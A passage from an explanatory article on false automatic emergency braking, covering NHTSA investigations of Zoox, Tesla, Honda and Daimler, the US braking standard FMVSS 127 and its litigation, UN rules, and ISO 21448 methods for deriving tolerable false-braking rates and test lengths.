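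Nobody in a driverless car can press the pedal, so $r$ is close to 1 and each needless stop continues to the end. Zoox was testing such cars when NHTSA opened its investigation, although the two crashes that prompted it involved cars with a safety driver.

### Zoox: four collisions and a recall

In both crashes, in April 2024, a motorcycle ran into the back of the test car. According to the chronology Zoox filed with its recall, the first was in Las Vegas on 24 April. The car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and crossed from left to right within the car's lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. Both false positives came from bad predictions about real road users, not from a shadow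 or a bridge.

Companies that operate automated vehicles must report certain crashes to NHTSA, so the agency could investigate Zoox without complaints from owners. It opened the case on 10 May 2024 and described the injuries as minor in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024). It then asked Zoox for data on hard braking, which the company identified using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. In its closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. The reporting rules did not cover one of the four, so it would not have been found from the crash reports alone.

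Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the severity was low and such situations were unlikely. NHTSA later closed the Tesla case on similar reasoning. But after meeting with the agency on 4 March 2025, Zoox decided to file a recall "in light of NHTSA's position", and filed it on 13 March.

The injuries help explain the difference in treatment more than the braking does. A rider who hits the back of a car has no bodywork to protect him, and three of Zoox's four collisions hurt somebody. Four collisions is also a high count for a fleet of 258 vehicles, though test cars cover more miles than private ones and NHTSA published no mileage. But the recall has limited significance, because it had very little effect on Zoox beyond publicity. The company had finished updating its software by November 2024, four months before it filed. A recall to replace the radars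 in 250,000 trucks would be a much harder decision for both the manufacturer and NHTSA.

### Crashes, injuries and one disputed death

A crash count alone doesn't settle a case either. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars around car parks by phone. It had reports of about 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million cars, but no reports of injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Electrek quotes the agency's reasons as "low incident occurrence and low incident severity". The crashes mostly caused minor damage at low speed, and NHTSA gave them less weight than Zoox's four.

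Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System is a true emergency-braking function. NHTSA counted 93 injury incidents but only 47 crashes involving the system in the CR-V and Accord, so at least 46 of the injury incidents had no recorded crash. Presumably the braking itself hurt some people, for example when a seat belt locked, though the agency's summary doesn't explain the gap. Daily Hornet misreported the figures as 93 people injured in 47 crashes, but NHTSA was counting incidents, not people.

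On the upgrade form for the Daimler investigation, NHTSA entered one fatality incident, from Daimler's own reports, but zero fatalities. The text below the table refers to "one report with a fatality". The zero is probably a count that nobody filled in, because the same column has 11 injury incidents and zero injured people. So one report in the file involves a death, and NHTSA has not said that false braking caused it. The form also gives two totals for reports from Daimler, 345 in the table and 315 in the text.

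NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists three injury incidents for the Honda Insight and Passport in its table and two in its text. None of these discrepancies would change a decision, but an error of one injury matters more in a case that depends on a few injuries than an error of a thousand complaints would have in the Tesla case.

### What a complaint count measures

Tesla's 25,900 incidents come to about 3,700 per 100,000 vehicles, compared with roughly 140 for Daimler and 100 for the Honda CR-V and Accord. But the crash figures were zero for Tesla, about 10 per 100,000 for Daimler and fewer than 2 for those Hondas. Heavy trucks usually cover far more miles a year than private cars, which explains some of Daimler's crash rate but not Tesla's higher complaint rate.

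Publicity explains part of that lead. Owners had sent in 354 complaints over the nine months before the Tesla case opened, about 39 a month. By 4 May 2022, eleven weeks after it opened, NHTSA (2022) had 758, so the rate had roughly quadrupled to about 160 a month. Tesla was releasing firmware updates in those weeks, so the cars are unlikely to have become four times worse. More likely, owners heard about the investigation and reported earlier incidents. In its closing summary, NHTSA also noted that complaints had coincided with the earlier recall, the opening of the case and press coverage.

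If attention inflated the count in 2022, the lack of it must have lowered the counts of 45, 19 and 3 in later years. Some owners also stop complaining because they get used to the fault or no longer use cruise control. The updates probably helped, but complaint numbers can't show by how much. The starting figure is uncertain too, because in 2026 the agency put the number of complaints when the investigation opened at 314, not 354, without explaining the change.

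A count can also be far too low. When the Daimler case opened, NHTSA had 18 complaints and no crashes. The records Daimler later handed over contained 21 crash reports. Truck drivers and fleet operators probably complain to the manufacturer or the dealer before they contact NHTSA. Crashes can also be missed because a driver who hits a braking truck from behind has no way of knowing that a bridge had triggered the braking.

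Some complaints are about correct braking, because a driver who never saw the cyclist will describe a justified stop as a phantom one. Honda made a similar argument, telling NHTSA that some customers possibly had an inadequate understanding of the system and its limitations. The agency answered that many owners said dealers had been unable to reproduce the braking or had called it normal operation. Neither point establishes what happened in any particular car. A dealer's failure to reproduce a rare false alarm on a short test drive is almost no evidence against it, and a system in "normal operation" can still brake falsely if its threshold is too low.

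### The missing half of the trade-off

NHTSA seems to have recognised that it can't calculate an error rate from complaints. In its 2022 letter to Honda, it asked about sensors, glare and radar reflections. In its 2024 letter, it also asked for the ROC curve, any requirements on the false-positive rate, the thresholds for each stage of warning and braking, and the maximum deceleration at each stage. It made the same requests to Daimler on 27 April 2026, when that case was still open, and also asked how the company had reduced false positives during development, including any assessment of the hazards that arise without a fault. The Honda CR-V and Accord case also appears to still be open. Manufacturers can ask for confidential treatment of their answers, so the ROC curves may never become public.

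NHTSA accepted Zoox's data showing that the hard-braking incidents had stopped after the update. It published nothing on whether the updated cars also brake later or more weakly for real hazards, as one would expect if Zoox had only raised a threshold. Without that information, it is hard to say whether the update was an improvement.

The Daimler investigation has the same gap. The trucks came with either Wabco OnGuard or one of three versions of Daimler's own Detroit Assurance system. NHTSA found that the three Detroit Assurance versions were failing at similar rates, while OnGuard had a significantly lower claim rate on the same models and model years. OnGuard may be the better classifier, with fewer false positives at the same recall, or it may brake less readily, in which case it would miss more of the stopped cars and pedestrians it is meant to detect. Claims about needless braking aren't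 enough to tell which explanation is right, and the agency has published no miss rate for either system.

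## The US braking standard: testing for missed pedestrians and false activations

Owner complaints reveal needless braking, but not how often the same cars fail to brake. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 tests new cars for both errors. A car fails if it touches a dummy vehicle or pedestrian, or if it brakes sharply for a steel plate. Congress ordered a braking rule in 2021. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), and amended it that November. It covers cars, vans and pickups of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg).

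Twenty manufacturers had promised in 2016 to fit emergency braking, and about 90% of the light vehicles built in 2022 had it. But the promise covered only low speeds, and NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths occur in crashes above 25 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, estimated that existing systems halve front-to-rear crashes and reduce pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. In 2019 more than 6,000 pedestrians died on US roads, and 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when cameras work worst.

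### What the car has to do

| Test | Approach speed | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped or slower vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | Up to 80 km/h (50 mph) | No contact |
| Stopped or slower vehicle ahead, driver brakes too weakly | Up to 100 km/h (62 mph) | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead starts to brake, 12 to 40 m in front | 50 or 80 km/h | No contact |
| Pedestrian in or entering the lane | Up to 50–65 km/h (31–40 mph), depending on the scenario | No contact |
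| Steel trench plate on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of extra braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of extra braking |

In the pedestrian tests, a mannequin crosses from either side, runs out from behind parked cars, stands in the lane or walks along it. Several of these tests are repeated in darkness, with low beams and with high beams.

Above 50 mph, the test assumes that the driver also brakes, although news reports often say that cars must stop by themselves from 62 mph. A robot presses the pedal too gently to avoid the crash, and the car must supply the remaining braking. As NHTSA (2024) explained in its reply to the carmakers' petitions, outside the track tests the system must brake when a collision with a vehicle is imminent at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (6 to 90 mph), and for a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h (6 to 45 mph).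 At speeds above the tested ones, it does not have to prevent the collision.

Both false-activation tests use scenes that a sensor could misread as dangerous. One test uses the kind of plate that made a Freightliner truck brake in NHTSA's research. In the other, the test car drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart, so a system that misjudges their position by a lane's width will brake for one of them. The car drives through each scene with and without the driver braking, and the limit applies to any deceleration beyond what the driver's braking produces.

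The limit of 0.25 g is about 2.5 metres per second squared, roughly what a driver uses to stop for a traffic light. It restricts how hard the car brakes but not for how long. A car that braked just under the limit for three seconds would slow by about 16 mph and still pass. Some of the Tesla slowdowns in the complaints were harder than the limit allows and others were gentler, but the standard's tests would not have covered any of them, because the standard applies only to emergency braking.

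### What a few runs can show

If a car brakes needlessly once in every 1,000 times it drives between parked cars, it has a 99.9% chance of passing a single run of the test. But if its owner drives through 20 such gaps a day, it will brake needlessly about seven times a year. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a false activation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

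Misses are easier to measure on a track than needless braking. Every run with a mannequin in the road contains a hazard, so a few dozen runs will expose a car that hits pedestrians one time in ten. Needless braking can happen in any of the billions of harmless scenes that cars encounter, and the tests cover only two of them. Passing the standard is therefore much stronger evidence that a car avoids misses than that it avoids needless braking, even though the pass condition for each looks equally strict.

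Still, the two false-activation tests are useful for catching errors that recur. If a car's radar consistently mistakes a steel plate for a stopped vehicle, one run will show it. The tests cannot detect false activations caused by anything else, such as shadows, overhead signs or guard rails on a bend, and manufacturers know the two test scenes in advance.

NHTSA also considered replacing these tests, either by having manufacturers document that they had followed engineering process standards, a category that includes ISO 21448, or by having cars store data on their activations. Only the stored data could have measured how often false activations, which are rare, occur across a fleet, and someone would still have had to determine which activations were false. The final rule adopted neither alternative and kept the track tests.

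### The price of unwanted braking

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report. None of these headline figures includes a separate cost for unwanted braking. In November 2026 NHTSA asked the public for data on false activations and on the safety risks of unexpected braking, which suggests it still had no estimate it trusted.

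Americans buy roughly 15 million light vehicles a year, so if the standard's net benefit belongs to one year's production, it comes to about $390 to $480 per vehicle. If each fright from needless braking is valued at a dollar, a car would have to brake needlessly about 400 more times over its life than without the standard to cancel that benefit. Annoyance alone is unlikely to do that. Injuries could, but only if the extra false activations hurt people on a scale comparable to the thousands of injuries the standard prevents. NHTSA's investigations of existing cars have found nothing close to that scale, though those cars had systems designed for weaker requirements.

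The standard bans a control whose sole purpose is to turn emergency braking off, and NHTSA denied a petition to allow one. The ban would make it harder for drivers annoyed by false activations to turn the system off and lose its protection in real emergencies. But if the system is badly tuned, drivers would have to put up with the false activations.

### How a no-contact rule could cause phantom braking

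Carmakers object most strongly to the no-contact requirement at high speed. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, includes General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) quotes the group's president, John Bozzella, who predicted that the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". In November 2026 he said it would also make cars with emergency braking unpredictable and erratic to drive, Boursorama reported.

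The argument rests on how the time needed to stop grows with speed. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$. It must therefore start braking when the time to collision, the distance divided by the speed, is still

$$\frac{v}{2a}.$$

A car braking at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, must start braking at least 0.7 seconds away from an obstacle at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds away at 80 km/h, plus a few tenths of a second for the brakes to build up pressure. Steering round the obstacle takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, assuming the car moves two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared.

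At 40 km/h, the car can wait to brake until the driver can no longer swerve, so it rarely brakes for a driver who was about to change lanes. At 80 km/h, it has to brake about half a second before that point, so it will sometimes brake just before a driver who routinely overtakes late pulls out. This is a false positive, since no collision was coming. A better camera would not prevent it, because the uncertainty is about what the driver intends.

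The test with a braking vehicle ahead is harder still. If both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 0.5 g, the same rough arithmetic shows that the test car must reach full braking within about 1.4 seconds. At that moment the gap is still 7 metres and the car is closing at only 24 km/h. A similar situation occurs in dense traffic whenever the driver ahead brakes firmly for a moment and then releases the brake. The Alliance asked NHTSA to lower the maximum speeds and adjust the headways, citing the agency's own data on how difficult this test is for cars.

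The carmakers also petitioned to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, which would have had little effect on phantom braking. Braking from 10 km/h to a standstill takes half a metre, so at 80 km/h the allowance would let the car start braking about 0.02 seconds later. The variation between runs is much larger: in NHTSA's research with three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 80 km/h, a car that starts braking 0.15 seconds too late hits the target at about 26 km/h.

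Their proposal to allow repeat runs would have mattered more. A car would have passed if it avoided contact in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused, and the standard doesn't limit how many tests the agency may run. If a car has a 1% chance of contact in each run, it has about an 18% chance of failing at least one of 20 single runs. Under the five-of-seven rule, its chance of failing at least one of 20 test conditions would be less than 0.1%. A manufacturer whose car must pass every run needs a safety margin, and the easiest way to get one is to make the car brake earlier.

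### NHTSA's reply

NHTSA rejected both requests because it considered the requirements practicable and said they meet the need for safety. It had no reason to think that the variation was unique to emergency braking, and it made each manufacturer responsible for the variation between its own cars. It wrote that the standard requires the car not to touch the target, but doesn't specify when the car must brake or how hard.

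That lets manufacturers escape the trade-off, since a car that brakes harder or recognises hazards sooner can avoid contact without acting on weaker evidence. A car that manages 10 metres per second squared can start braking from 80 km/h at 1.1 seconds before impact instead of 1.4. NHTSA pointed to brake tests in which most vehicles stopped much better than the law requires. But a manufacturer can also pass by braking too early. NHTSA declined to define when a collision is "imminent", and in November 2024 it removed the word from the test for vehicles ahead to make clear that the test does not evaluate timing. A car that brakes for a stopped vehicle much sooner than necessary therefore passes the miss tests, and could fail only the tests with the plate and the parked cars.

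Whether carmakers would move along their curves or improve them depends on how close the technology was to meeting the standard in 2024. The Alliance pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's tests of 2023 models could avoid contact in every scenario and at every speed, and it failed some runs under the toughest conditions. NHTSA answered that the law allows it to force the development of technology, that the car cost less than the market average, and that its maker had not designed it for the new standard. In IIHS tests, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models.

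The jump to 56% is impressive, but it shows only that cars missed fewer pedestrians. Neither NHTSA nor the Alliance supported its case with false-activation rates for the cars that passed. If those cars brake needlessly no more often than their predecessors, NHTSA is right that better technology can meet the standard, but if they do so more often, the carmakers' objection has merit. The Alliance's members could best settle this because they have the data from their own fleets.

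### The UN regulations

Europe, Japan and many other countries apply UN rules that resolve the conflict differently. UN Regulation 152, for cars and vans, requires a car to avoid hitting a stationary car only at speeds up to about 40 km/h. From 60 km/h, the top test speed, it may still hit the target at 35 km/h. A car that decelerates at 8 metres per second squared can meet both limits even if it waits to brake until about 0.7 seconds before impact, when it is too late to swerve. Testers run each scenario twice and may add a third run if one fails, within an overall cap on failures. The regulation therefore includes much of what the US carmakers asked for, but it allows harder impacts at speed.

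UN Regulation 131, for lorries and buses, includes a false-reaction test similar to the American one. The vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart and must neither warn nor brake. The US test tolerates mild braking but uses a higher speed. Regulation 152 relies more on an assessment before approval, in which the manufacturer must show that its design avoids braking when a driver would not expect a collision. US law has no such approval step because manufacturers certify their own cars. A fixed track test suits that system better than a judgement about design, though it covers fewer situations.

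### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the standard. The Alliance claims in the suit that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology. Three days after the petition, the incoming Trump administration froze new rules across the government. In February, according to the National Law Review, the Department of Transportation asked the court to suspend the case while the department reviewed the standard, and the court agreed. The case was still pending in November 2026.

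NHTSA said in September 2025 that it planned to give carmakers two more years to comply, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* (2025). It published the proposal on 24 November 2026. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposed rule with 60 days for comments. Large manufacturers would have until September 2031 and small ones until September 2032. Until NHTSA adopts the change, the legal deadline for large manufacturers remains 1 September 2029.

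NHTSA has changed its assessment of the technology since 2024. It now says that progress has been slower than expected and that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These findings are compatible with the IIHS result, which came from a single scenario at 70 km/h, but they weaken the confidence that NHTSA drew from it. In the notice, as quoted by Land Line, NHTSA says that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and would then be barred from selling them. The proposal also clarifies the tolerances on test speeds and sets out how to check that a car can detect its own malfunctions. It keeps the no-contact requirement, but NHTSA is asking for comments on whether the requirements are practicable.

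Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and opposes any weakening of the standard. The group, an alliance of insurers with consumer, medical and police organisations, argues that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. This argument is weak because the figure includes cars with any such system, whether or not they could pass the tests. The group's argument about the harm of waiting is stronger. By NHTSA's estimate, a two-year delay would mean about 720 fewer lives saved, minus any that manufacturers save through voluntary improvements in the meantime.

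## ISO 21448: from tolerable risk to a test target

The US braking standard sets no limit on how often a car may brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. ISO 21448, an international standard, gives developers a method for setting such a limit and testing against it. It deals with hazards that arise while every part works as built, such as a stop for a shadow. A stop caused by a broken wire falls under an older standard, ISO 26262. The goal of ISO 21448 is safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from the hazards it covers. The standard applies to emergency braking and every level of automated driving. Work on it began in 2016, and the final version appeared in June 2022.

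ISO 21448 has some legal weight in Europe. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in the standard, and that German rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. All five authors work at the German Aerospace Center, and their paper is one of the closest public readings of the standard, which is behind a paywall.

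### From hazard to release

Developers first specify what the function should do, then list its hazardous behaviours, which are things the car might do that could lead to harm. One of the standard's own examples is emergency braking for no reason, according to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Such braking can cause a rear-end collision or throw a passenger off balance. If people can generally control every resulting hazard, or if none of the hazards causes harm, developers can document this and drop the behaviour from the analysis. Rear-end collisions meet neither condition, so needless braking stays in the analysis.

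For each behaviour that remains in the analysis, developers set an acceptance criterion that represents the absence of unreasonable risk, for example a maximum rate of injuries per hour of driving. They then look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off the behaviour, such as low sun or a steel plate on the road. If the risk looks too high, they change the design or restrict where the function may operate, and start again.

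The developer then sets a validation target, a value used to argue that the criterion is met, such as a number of hours on the road without a needless stop. The tests must cover known dangerous scenarios and look for unknown ones, for example through long drives in ordinary traffic. If the evidence is good enough, the developer releases the function and keeps monitoring it in the field, partly to check whether the estimate of risk at release was right.

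Besides a low average risk, the standard requires that no known scenario lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A car that rarely hits anyone but regularly fails to recognise people in wheelchairs would therefore not meet it.

Harm in this standard means injury to people, not property damage or annoyance. The 25,900 Tesla incidents without a collision would enter the calculation only through the chance that a similar incident might injure someone.

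### Choosing a tolerable rate

The standard lists four rationales on which a developer can base an acceptance criterion, and permits others:

| Rationale | What it demands |
|---|---|
| As good as existing systems (GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*) | The new system is, overall, at least as safe as comparable systems already in use |
| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes |
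| As low as reasonably practicable | The developer reduces the risk until further reduction is no longer reasonably feasible |
| Minimal endogenous mortality | The system adds no noticeable risk to the lowest natural death rate of any age group |

Different criteria for tolerable risk can lead to very different targets. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at about one per million hours. A developer who only wants to match human drivers could use that rate as the target. The three, who work at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, argue that society will tolerate far fewer deaths from machines, and propose one per billion hours, a figure they took from airbags and aviation. ISO 21448 doesn't settle which target is right, and the choice changes the amount of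 testing by a factor of 1,000.

### The derivation in Annex C.2

Injuries are too rare to test for directly, so an annex to the standard works backwards from the harm to the behaviour that leads to it. It writes the tolerable rate of harm, $A_H$, as a product:

$$A_H = R_{HB}\cdot P(E\mid HB)\cdot P(C\mid E)\cdot P(S\mid C)$$

$R_{HB}$ is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probability that the behaviour happens in circumstances where it can do harm, the probability that the people involved can't control the situation, and the probability that the result is as severe as the criterion assumes. The following values for needless braking are invented:

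| Quantity | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $A_H$ | 10⁻⁸ per hour | Tolerable rate of severe injuries from needless braking |
| $P(E\mid HB)$ | 0.05 | Another vehicle is close behind |
| $P(C\mid E)$ | 0.1 | Neither driver prevents the collision |
| $P(S\mid C)$ | 0.01 | The collision severely injures somebody |

The three probabilities multiply to 5·10⁻⁵. Dividing $A_H$ by this gives

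$$R_{HB} = \frac{10^{-8}}{5\cdot 10^{-5}} = 2\cdot 10^{-4}\ \text{per hour},$$

or one needless stop every 5,000 hours. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would together make 200 needless stops a day and cause about four severe injuries a year.

The second step turns the rate into a test. If needless stops occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in $\tau$ hours is $e^{-R_{HB}\tau}$. The developer wants a car that only just reaches the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a stop. With $\alpha$ as the confidence level, here 95%, the required time is

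$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{R_{HB}} = \frac{3.0}{2\cdot 10^{-4}} \approx 15{,}000\ \text{hours}.$$

Fifty test cars driving eight hours a day could finish in about five weeks. Testing for the injuries themselves would take 300 million hours.

$P(C\mid E)$ accounts for the driver's ability to override the brakes, so a limit that relies on drivers to cancel most needless stops is only as reliable as that estimate.

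The annex presents this formula for hazardous behaviour in general, with artificial numbers, and also gives an example for unwanted emergency braking. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that people cause, and allows the system to brake needlessly at most once in that distance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country's vehicles drive a trillion kilometres a year and have 500,000 such collisions. The limit is then one needless braking per 2 million km, and the test at 95% confidence is about 6 million km.

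Betschinske and colleagues read this as a positive risk balance. They note that it is too strict because most needless stops don't cause a collision, but also too lenient because emergency braking doesn't prevent every rear-end collision and so should not be allowed to cause as many as people do. If it prevents half of them, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates for existing systems, the limit should be one stop per 4 million km, and the test distance doubles to 12 million km.

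### What the test hours prove

The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67% and that 99% would make the test 4.6 times as long. That factor actually applies to 63%, the level at which the test lasts exactly one average interval between events. With the invented numbers above, the test takes 5,000 hours at 63% confidence, 15,000 at 95% and 23,000 at 99%. At 63%, a car that brakes needlessly at exactly the maximum allowed rate has a 37% chance of passing, which seems too high for a safety test.

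A zero-event test can also fail a good car. A car that brakes needlessly at a tenth of the allowed rate still has a 26% chance of a needless stop during the 15,000 hours, and so of failing. To have a 90% chance of passing, its rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit. This gives the developer a reason to raise the braking threshold well beyond what the acceptance criterion calls for, and the car then misses more real hazards. Allowing one needless stop would lengthen the test to about 23,700 hours, but the developer has to decide on that beforehand, because extending a test after a failure makes a bad car more likely to pass by luck.

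Needless stops also tend to recur at the same places, so 15,000 hours on the same few routes provide much less information than 15,000 hours spread across a country, although the same formula applies to both. The standard leaves it to the developer to argue that the routes cover the situations in which customers will drive.

### Objections to the derivation

Putze and colleagues first object to the formula's conditional probabilities, which make severity depend only on whether people could control the situation. Severity also depends on how hard the vehicle brakes, as with the Daimler trucks, so the correct factor is the probability of a severe injury given the loss of control, the circumstances and the vehicle's behaviour.

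The formula also deals with one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same injury. A car might brake for nothing, brake too hard for a real but distant obstacle, or swerve into the path of someone behind. If each gets the full $A_H$, the total risk can be three times the tolerable one. Putze and colleagues propose adding up every combination of triggering condition $T$, behaviour $B$ and hazardous event $E$ that can lead to the harm $H$:

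$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T)$$

If the developer splits the invented budget equally between three behaviours, each has to stay below one event in 15,000 hours, and the zero-event test for each takes 45,000 hours. The same 45,000 hours of driving can test all three. The inequality holds only if the developer has found all the combinations, which is the hard part.

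The probabilities, which the annex treats as known from field data, depend on the car. Putze and colleagues give the example of an automated car that can only operate when it follows another vehicle, and therefore meets ice falling from lorries far more often than other cars do. Likewise, the invented 5% chance of a vehicle close behind might really be 20% if the software mostly brakes needlessly in dense traffic, which would cut the tolerable rate to a quarter, or one stop in 20,000 hours. Errors in the factors multiply, so a developer who underestimates each of the three by half sets a limit eight times too lenient.

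The most consequential objection may be that the standard doesn't require any of this arithmetic. Its binding text has few requirements, and none of the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy requires a developer to quantify the risk. Its leading examples of criteria are numerical, but it also accepts qualitative ones, so one developer could claim compliance with a rate and 15,000 hours of driving, and another with an argument without numbers. Putze and colleagues also found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard and triggering condition both rely on the term.

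### A rate for missed objects

The same method works for the opposite error, a late or missed detection. Another part of the annex, as Betschinske and colleagues describe it, sets a limit on the collisions that follow. The car can only miss an object that is there, so the rate of misses is the rate at which objects appear multiplied by the probability that the car misses one.

As an invented example, suppose the developer tolerates one such collision per million hours, and an object that the car must detect appears every ten hours. The car may then miss one object in 100,000, and the developer needs about 300,000 encounters without a miss to demonstrate this at 95% confidence. These would take 3 million hours on the road, or about eight years on a track that managed 100 runs a day. The calculation therefore helps only a developer who can get encounters faster than they occur in traffic, from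 recorded drives or simulation.

With a limit for each error, the developer looks for a threshold that satisfies both limits, rather than the one with the lowest cost under the cost formula. If the detector is good enough, a range of thresholds satisfies both, and the developer can choose among them. If it isn't, no threshold works, and the developer has to improve the detector or restrict the function, for example to lower speeds.

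### Ghosts and misses

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed something similar for self-driving cars five years before the standard appeared. They distinguish two kinds of safety-relevant perception error, ghosts (false detections) and misses (undetected dangers), and account for each separately. They argue that mileage alone cannot validate a rate of one death per billion hours, because it would take about 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Even 30 billion miles, or a billion hours, without a death would give only 63% confidence that the rate had been met, and 95% confidence would take about 90 billion miles.

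They propose redundancy, with three separate sensing subsystems that each judge the scene and a car that follows the majority. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and the errors are independent, two of them are wrong in the same hour about three times in 10 billion hours. That is below the target, so engineers only have to validate each subsystem to one error in 100,000 hours. The authors claim that roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough.

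A majority vote among three sensors can reduce both misses and false positives, whereas requiring both sensors in a pair to agree lowers recall. If each of the three sensors has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, the vote raises recall to about 99.3% and cuts the false-positive rate to about 0.03%.

All of this assumes that the subsystems' errors are independent. If one error in 100 coincides with an error in another subsystem, because fog or heavy spray affects both, double errors occur about three times in 10 million hours, 300 times too often. Betschinske and colleagues, who discuss redundancy as a way to shorten tests, note that developers must know the system's internals in detail to rule out shared weaknesses. They also doubt that a fully independent second channel is economically feasible for a function as complex as emergency braking.

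The budget also covers only sensing. For planning, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want formal rules on safe distances and right of way, because other drivers react to what the car does and recorded data cannot show those reactions. Zoox's needless braking came from faulty predictions, so a budget for ghost detections would probably not have caught it.

### Shortening the test

Betschinske and colleagues, whose work was funded by the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing of driver assistance and automated driving systems. They concluded that none can fully replace road testing. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but most of the reasons they give are easy to check.

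Emergency braking software predicts a collision before it decides whether to brake, so developers could count false predictions, which are more frequent than needless stops. If one false prediction in 500 leads to braking, the limit of one needless stop in 5,000 hours allows one false prediction every ten hours, and a test without any takes only 30 hours. But developers must first show that the share is no more than one in 500. That takes about 1,500 false predictions without a single braking, and at one every ten hours they take 15,000 hours to collect. The method therefore saves time only if the false predictions come from recordings of earlier cars, and the developer then has to show that the new car's false predictions resemble the old ones. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for showing this.

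Bayesian statistics, which updates an initial assumption about the rate (the prior) with data, can also reduce the calculated test length. Jeffreys' prior, a common default, reduces the 15,000 hours to about 9,600 because it gives extra weight to rates near zero. A flat prior gives 15,000 hours again, and the paper recommends using it unless there is a good reason to choose another. Sequential testing, which checks the evidence as it comes in, mainly helps after a needless stop, when the developer can continue the test instead of starting again as a conventional test would require.

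They are more hopeful about extreme value analysis, which estimates the rate of rare events from how often the car comes close to them. In studies of recorded driving, it produced collision estimates consistent with accident statistics from far less data than a conventional test needs, but the results depend heavily on how the analyst measures closeness. Replaying recorded sensor data through new software is already common and spares the developer a new road test after each software change, but it fails when the sensors change. Testing a catalogue of scenarios has wide support, but no measure of how many scenarios are enough has been accepted.

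### From a rate to a detector threshold

To set the threshold of the camera software, an engineer has to convert the hourly rate for the whole car into a rate for the detector. Later stages filter the detections before the car brakes, by tracking each object, comparing it with the radar data and checking whether it is in the car's path. The toy detector from the first section produced a run of false detections about every 278 hours. If the car may brake needlessly once in 5,000 hours, the later stages have to stop 17 of every 18 runs. If they stop only nine in ten, the detector can produce at most one run every 500 hours. The engineer then raises the threshold until the detector meets that limit on recorded drives, and checks that the miss rate is still within its own limit.

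The weakest part of this calculation is the share of false detections that the later stages stop. Engineers have to measure it on the finished car, and it changes when any of these stages changes. The false detections that get through are also likely to be the persistent ones, which a higher threshold removes last. The standard mentions performance targets for single components but doesn't define the term, so it offers little help with this step.

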